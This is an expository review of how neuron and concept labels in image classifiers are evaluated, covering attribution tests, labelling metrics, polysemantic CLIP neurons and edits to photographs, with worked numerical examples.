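Kumar and Ahuja (CVPR 2026) tested the final hidden layer instead of pixels. They studied methods that explain a class with a few concept directions in activation space, each with an importance score. They require that someone who knows only how strongly each concept is present can recover the network's logits by multiplying each strength by its importance and adding the results.

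The first experiment tested whether the paper's own measure works. It used a ResNet-50 with about 100 classes, where the classifier's own weights can serve as a perfect explanation. It then randomized the importances, and finally the directions as well.

| Explanation | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own weights | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 |
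| Random importances and directions | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The probability error is 0 if the reconstructed probabilities match the network's and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With random importances, the reconstruction nearly always has the right top class, but its error is almost as large as that of a completely random explanation. For example, if the network gives "car" a probability of 95 percent and the reconstruction gives it 9 percent, with the rest spread thinly over the other classes, the top class can be the same even though the error is 0.86. An older measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it doesn't use the importances.

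None of the seven published methods tested reproduced the network's output well. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. CRAFT, a widely used method, had an error of 0.878, although its top class matched the network's 90.6 percent of the time. The test puts methods like CRAFT at a disadvantage because they find the concepts for each class using only pictures of that class. A concept learned from pictures of cars may be meaningless on a picture of a zebra, but the test still uses it to reconstruct the "car" logit for that picture.

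The study didn't test IG. In the final linear layer, IG from a zero baseline would pass if it kept every neuron, because its attributions add up to each logit minus a constant. Problems arise when a researcher keeps only the neurons with sensible labels. If the neurons labelled "wheel", "windscreen" and "headlight" together contribute 3 points to a "car" logit of 12, the labelled part of the explanation leaves out most of the logit, even if those 3 points are enough to put "car" first. This is a reason to report how much of each logit the labelled neurons account for, including the logits of the classes that lost. Earlier layers need a different test, because the logits are not a weighted sum of those layers' activations.

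## When the neuron matters but its concept label is wrong

An IG attribution depends on a neuron's activations, its gradients and the baseline, so renaming the neuron doesn't change it. Suppose a neuron labelled "wheel" really responds to asphalt and adds 2 points to the "car" logit. Its attribution is 2 whether the label is "wheel" or "asphalt". The number is correct, but a report that the "wheel" neuron adds 2 points to "car" will mislead anyone who takes it as a statement about wheels. The attribution check can't detect a wrong label, so the label has to be tested separately.

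### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pets and nothing else. It processes six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three simple measures rate four possible labels as follows:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | IoU |
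|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we only check whether the activating pictures fit the label, "animal" scores as well as "pet". "Dog" and "cat" also score as well as "pet" if we only check whether pictures that fit the label activate the neuron. Of these measures, only IoU gives the correct label, "pet", a higher score than the other three.

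The two sanity checks described under concept scores test metrics for the same weaknesses, using real neurons. One check deletes correct labels to imitate a concept label that is too narrow, and the other adds false labels to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in each check. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Among those that failed, the share of activating pictures that fit the label didn't fall for any neuron when the researchers added false labels. The share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron fell for only 46 percent of neurons when they deleted correct ones.

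Most failures occur with rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show wheels, and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. Wrongly labeling 100 other pictures "wheel" cuts the IoU from 1 to 0.5, but the share of pictures on which label and neuron agree falls only from 1 to 0.99.

Human ratings usually miss labels that are too broad, because raters see only the pictures that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. The 71 percent acceptance rate for Network Dissection's labels came from a test of this kind. Raters would easily accept "wheel" as the label for a neuron that responds only to bicycle wheels. If that neuron's attribution to "car" were close to zero, a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores car wheels.

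A better test is to have people judge pictures from the neuron's whole range of activations, then correlate their judgements with those activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that doing this for every picture in the dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and label. Raters made mistakes about 13 percent of the time. With 100 wheel pictures among 10,000, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark nearly 1,300 others.

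They cut the cost about 150-fold by showing raters mainly the pictures most likely to affect the correlation, correcting for the uneven sample, and combining several people's ratings with Bayes' rule.

### Neurons that also respond to other things

A label that passes a test on new pictures may still describe only a small part of what activates the neuron. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, labelled 64 neurons near the output of a scene classifier by concept induction, a search based on formal logic. For each neuron, a program compares the objects in pictures that activate it strongly with those in pictures that barely activate it, then searches about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for a description that separates the two sets.

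The researchers tested a label by searching Google Images for it. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the resulting pictures activated the neuron, regardless of how often other pictures activated it. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" was active on 88.7 percent of the crosswalk pictures, but also on 28.9 percent of pictures found with other labels. The researchers suspect that other parts of roads activate it.

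For some neurons the two rates are much closer. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, a follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), reports that the neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) was active on 95.5 percent of pictures with that label and 85.0 percent of those without. Counting only activations above 40 percent of the neuron's maximum reduced the second rate to 19.7 percent.

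The follow-up treats such figures as error margins. The "buffet" neuron's activation exceeded 20 percent of its maximum on 12.4 percent of pictures without a buffet, and the paper concludes that a detection at this level is wrong at most about 12.4 percent of the time. This doesn't follow, because the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron exceeds the threshold on all 10, it also does so on about 123 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten detections are wrong.

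Several neurons together indicate a concept more reliably than one neuron does. One "skyscraper" neuron was active on 54.9 percent of pictures without skyscrapers. That neuron and two others were all active on only 29.1 percent of those pictures, but on 95.4 percent of pictures with skyscrapers.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the original study with a different network and dataset. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which had significantly higher activations on pictures that fit the label. One of the three exceptions, labelled "cars", had an average activation of 1.66 on pictures of cars and 1.59 on other pictures.

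Suppose this neuron has a weight of 1 for the class "highway" in a final linear layer. With a zero baseline, its average attribution is 1.66 on pictures with cars and 1.59 on pictures without them. The neuron matters for the class, but its average contribution is only 0.07 higher on pictures with cars. Researchers can detect a wrong label like this by comparing a neuron's attribution to the same class on pictures with and without the concept.

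### Labels taken from the strongest activations

Many methods label a neuron using only the pictures that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from those pictures. They removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss for every picture in ImageNet's validation set. Loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. They combined the two changes and added up their absolute values over the pictures.

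| Pictures with the highest activations | Share of a neuron's effect, all layers | Share of a neuron's effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 (half of the set) | 77.5% | 84.6% |

MILAN, a method for describing neurons, uses the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most, and CLIP-Dissect usually uses the top 100. A picture in the top 100 has about eight times the effect of an average picture, but 98.5 percent of the total effect comes from pictures outside the top 100. Some of that 98.5 percent may be unimportant, because the total is a sum of absolute values and includes thousands of tiny changes in loss that don't alter any prediction.

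The missing pictures can also show something different, as with one neuron in the last group of layers that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Suppose it is labelled "snow", with an activation of 2 on pictures of huskies and a weight of 0.5 for "husky". It then adds 1 to the "husky" logit on every picture of a husky, even indoors. Someone who saw only the label and the attribution would conclude that the classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. That would be plausible, because many photographs of huskies have snow in them.

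Oikarinen and Weng describe neurons with weighted sums of up to ten concepts, such as 2 × "snow" + 1 × "dog". They also propose a test that links a description to its effect on the network. A model predicts the neuron's activation on each new picture from the description alone, and the researchers put this prediction in place of the real activation. They then compare the change in loss with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead:

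score = 1 − (total change in loss with the predicted activation) / (total change in loss with the average activation)

If the changes add up to 4 with the prediction and 10 with the average, the score is 0.6. A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The weighted sums scored more than three times as high as descriptions from older methods and did best overall in the crowd-sourced comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues. To use this test in the attribution check, a researcher would measure the change in the "car" logit instead of the loss. If the prediction from "wheel" barely preserves the neuron's effect on that logit, the label leaves out whatever makes the neuron matter for cars.

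### Polysemantic neurons in CLIP

The neuron that responds to both snow and dogs is polysemantic. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that such neurons are common in a version of CLIP with a vision transformer. Removing one neuron from this model has little effect because many others store the same concept and make up for the loss. They therefore measured a neuron's second-order effect, the part of its contribution that reaches the output through later attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture.

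The researchers could replace a neuron's second-order effect with its average for most pictures without losing much accuracy on ImageNet. Doing this for only the 100 pictures with the largest effects reduced accuracy considerably. They conclude that each neuron's effect is significant for fewer than 2 percent of pictures.

This result and the one for ResNet-50 can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In ResNet-50, the 2 percent of pictures with the highest activations accounted for only about 10 percent of a neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng rank pictures by activation, while Gandelsman and colleagues rank them by the size of the effect itself. The two studies also used different networks and measured different effects.

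The pictures on which a neuron has its largest effects often have little in common. Gandelsman and colleagues expressed each neuron's effect as a combination of phrases in CLIP's shared space for pictures and text. The top phrases for one neuron include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". If a labelling method called this neuron "car", the neuron could still have a large attribution to the class "yacht" because it serves both concepts. This explanation is simpler than the one the label would suggest, which is that the classifier mistakes parts of yachts for parts of cars.

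They also showed that these overlaps affect classification. They looked for words that share neurons with the wrong class and had an image generator combine these words with an object from the right class. Out of 100 pictures of dogs made this way, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from randomly chosen neurons. For ships and trucks, the figure was only 5.7, so a shared neuron usually isn't enough to change the class.

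A class average could easily hide this problem, because a few pictures may supply most of a neuron's attribution. It is better to rank the class's pictures by the neuron's attribution and look at the top ones. If half of them don't show the concept, the label is incomplete.

### Neurons that respond when a concept is absent

Labels normally describe what is in a picture, but a neuron can also be active because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define such a neuron as one whose activation falls when the missing concept appears. They found a neuron in ResNet-50 that is important for the class "Border collie". Features of that breed activate it, and features of another breed, the Leonberger, suppress it.

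A neuron like this needs only one positive and one negative weight:

a = ReLU(collie − Leonberger)

On a photograph of a Border collie, the collie signal might be 3 and the Leonberger signal 0, so the activation is 3. IG from a zero baseline attributes the whole activation to the collie signal. The Leonberger signal gets zero attribution because it is 0 both on the photograph and at the baseline. The attribution would be the same if the Leonberger signal had no connection to the neuron.

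Hesse and colleagues propose non-target attribution, which computes attributions for the same output on pictures of other classes. On a photograph of a Leonberger, the collie signal might be 2 and the Leonberger signal 3. The sum before the ReLU is −1, which IG divides into +2 for the collie signal and −3 for the Leonberger signal. The negative attribution shows that Leonberger features suppress the neuron. Using the sum before the ReLU is important because afterwards a suppressed neuron and one that has detected nothing both have an activation of zero.

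(An average baseline, like the one in the "beak" example earlier, can also give credit for an absence without using pictures of other classes. But the credit then depends on which pictures go into the average.)

Noisy gradients can also produce negative attributions, so Hesse and colleagues looked for image patches that minimise each neuron's activation. For each neuron in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 pictures with the highest activations and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each picture. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a patch chosen to suppress the neuron. The small drop with random patches shows that pasting something into the picture has little effect by itself.

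The same experiment tested whether the concept after "not" in Mu and Andreas's labels, such as "blue" in "water and not blue", suppresses the neuron. Patches showing that concept suppressed the neurons no more than random patches did. In these labels, "not" means that the neuron's active region doesn't overlap with the concept, which doesn't imply that the concept suppresses the neuron.

A classifier's reliance on the absence of a feature can also explain why a correction fails. In another experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training pictures came with a colourful patch, and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalises the network during training if the patch has a large attribution to "benign". The corrected network still recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions shown with a patch, because it treated the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant".

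Also penalising the patch's attribution to "malignant" raised this to 43 percent. On pictures without patches, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 percent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased pictures. The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

### Generating pictures of the concept

Dataset pictures limit any test of a label such as "wheel", because wheels usually appear with cars, roads and people. Image generators can make new pictures from the label alone. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* calls its version of this method SIEVE.

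SIEVE first discards neurons that don't respond clearly more strongly to some pictures than to others. For each remaining neuron, it crops the 20 pictures that activate the neuron most to the active region and groups similar crops. CLIP then supplies two concepts for each group, and an image generator makes pictures of every concept. The activation rate is the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron above a threshold that only 1 percent of the original pictures exceed.

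For one neuron in ResNet-18, CLIP proposed a small round beard and a curly, dense coat. The activation rate was 0.26 for the beard and 0.98 for the coat, so SIEVE rejects the beard. But 0.26 is 26 times the rate for the original pictures. Beards may activate the neuron weakly, or the generator may have added curly hair to some of the bearded faces.

On ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect's. Part of this lead is automatic, because SIEVE discards labels with a below-average rate and then recomputes the average. Without the verification step, its average was 73 percent. SIEVE averaged 75 percent on a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generator's pictures, and 84 percent on a network trained on ordinary scenes.

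A more basic weakness of the activation rate is that it can't detect a label that is too narrow, because it measures how many pictures of the concept activate the neuron but not what else does. If a neuron responds to all wheels, pictures of "bicycle wheel" will activate it just as reliably as pictures of "wheel". Oikarinen and colleagues note that tests on generated pictures generally favour labels that are too specific. A researcher could reduce this bias by also generating close alternatives, such as car wheels, steering wheels and round clocks, and checking whether they activate the neuron.

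### Changing the concept in a photograph

Generated pictures show whether a concept activates a neuron, but a claim about the class has to hold on pictures of the class. A direct test is to edit real photographs of cars and record both the neuron's activation and the "car" logit. Each photograph needs a control edit of the same size, for the same reason that Hesse and colleagues used random patches. The results for one photograph might look like this:

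| Version of the photograph | "Wheel" neuron | "Car" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Wheels erased | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Equal area of the doors erased | 3.8 | 11.5 |

Erasing the wheels changes both the neuron's activation and the "car" logit much more than the control edit does. This is good evidence that wheels activate the neuron and that they matter for "car". But it doesn't show that the wheels affect the logit through this neuron, because other neurons may respond to the wheels as well.

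To measure this neuron's share, the researcher can rerun the network on the original photograph and change only the neuron's activation, from 4.0 to the 1.0 it had without wheels. If the logit falls to 11.2, the change in this neuron alone accounts for 0.8 of the 3 points that the wheels contribute. The reverse test, pasting wheels into pictures that have none, is also useful because removing wheels may have little effect when the classifier can already recognise the car from its windscreen.

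### Testing both links on the same pictures

Wheels lead to "car" through a particular neuron only if wheels change the neuron's activation and that change affects the "car" logit. SIEVE, for example, reports a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds most to cats' eyes and whose removal mainly lowers accuracy on cat classes. This is evidence for both steps, but it doesn't show that the eyes activate the neuron in the images where removing it hurts the prediction.

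The two links can each hold on some pictures without ever holding on the same one. Suppose a neuron labelled "wheel" responds to wheels or asphalt, and its activation is the larger of the two signals. A second neuron responds only to roads. They contribute to "car" through a later neuron, which is active only if both of them are:

contribution to "car" = ReLU("wheel" activation + "road" activation − 3)

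A researcher tests the neuron on studio photographs, which have a plain background, and on street photographs of cars.

| | Studio, no wheel | Studio, wheel added | Street, wheels erased | Street, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wheel" neuron's activation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "Road" neuron's activation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution to "car" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| IG for the "wheel" neuron, zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

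Adding a wheel in the studio doesn't change the neuron's contribution to "car", because there is no road. Erasing the wheels on the street doesn't change it either, because the asphalt keeps the neuron active. Yet two other results together suggest that the classifier uses wheels to recognise cars. In the studio, adding a wheel raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 3, which seems to confirm the label. On the street, the neuron has an attribution of 1.5, and setting it to zero would remove all 3 points, so it clearly contributes to "car".

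IG can test both links if the baseline is the activations from the same photograph with its wheels erased, rather than zero. On a straight path in activation space, a neuron gets a nonzero attribution only if its activation differs between the two versions and that difference affects the logit. In the street example, the "wheel" neuron has an activation of 3 in both versions, so its attribution falls from 1.5 to 0.

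In the earlier example, erasing the wheels lowered the logit from 12.0 to 9.0, so the attributions of all the neurons in the layer would add up to 3.0. Repeating the calculation with the doors erased instead shows how much attribution a neuron gets from an edit unrelated to wheels.
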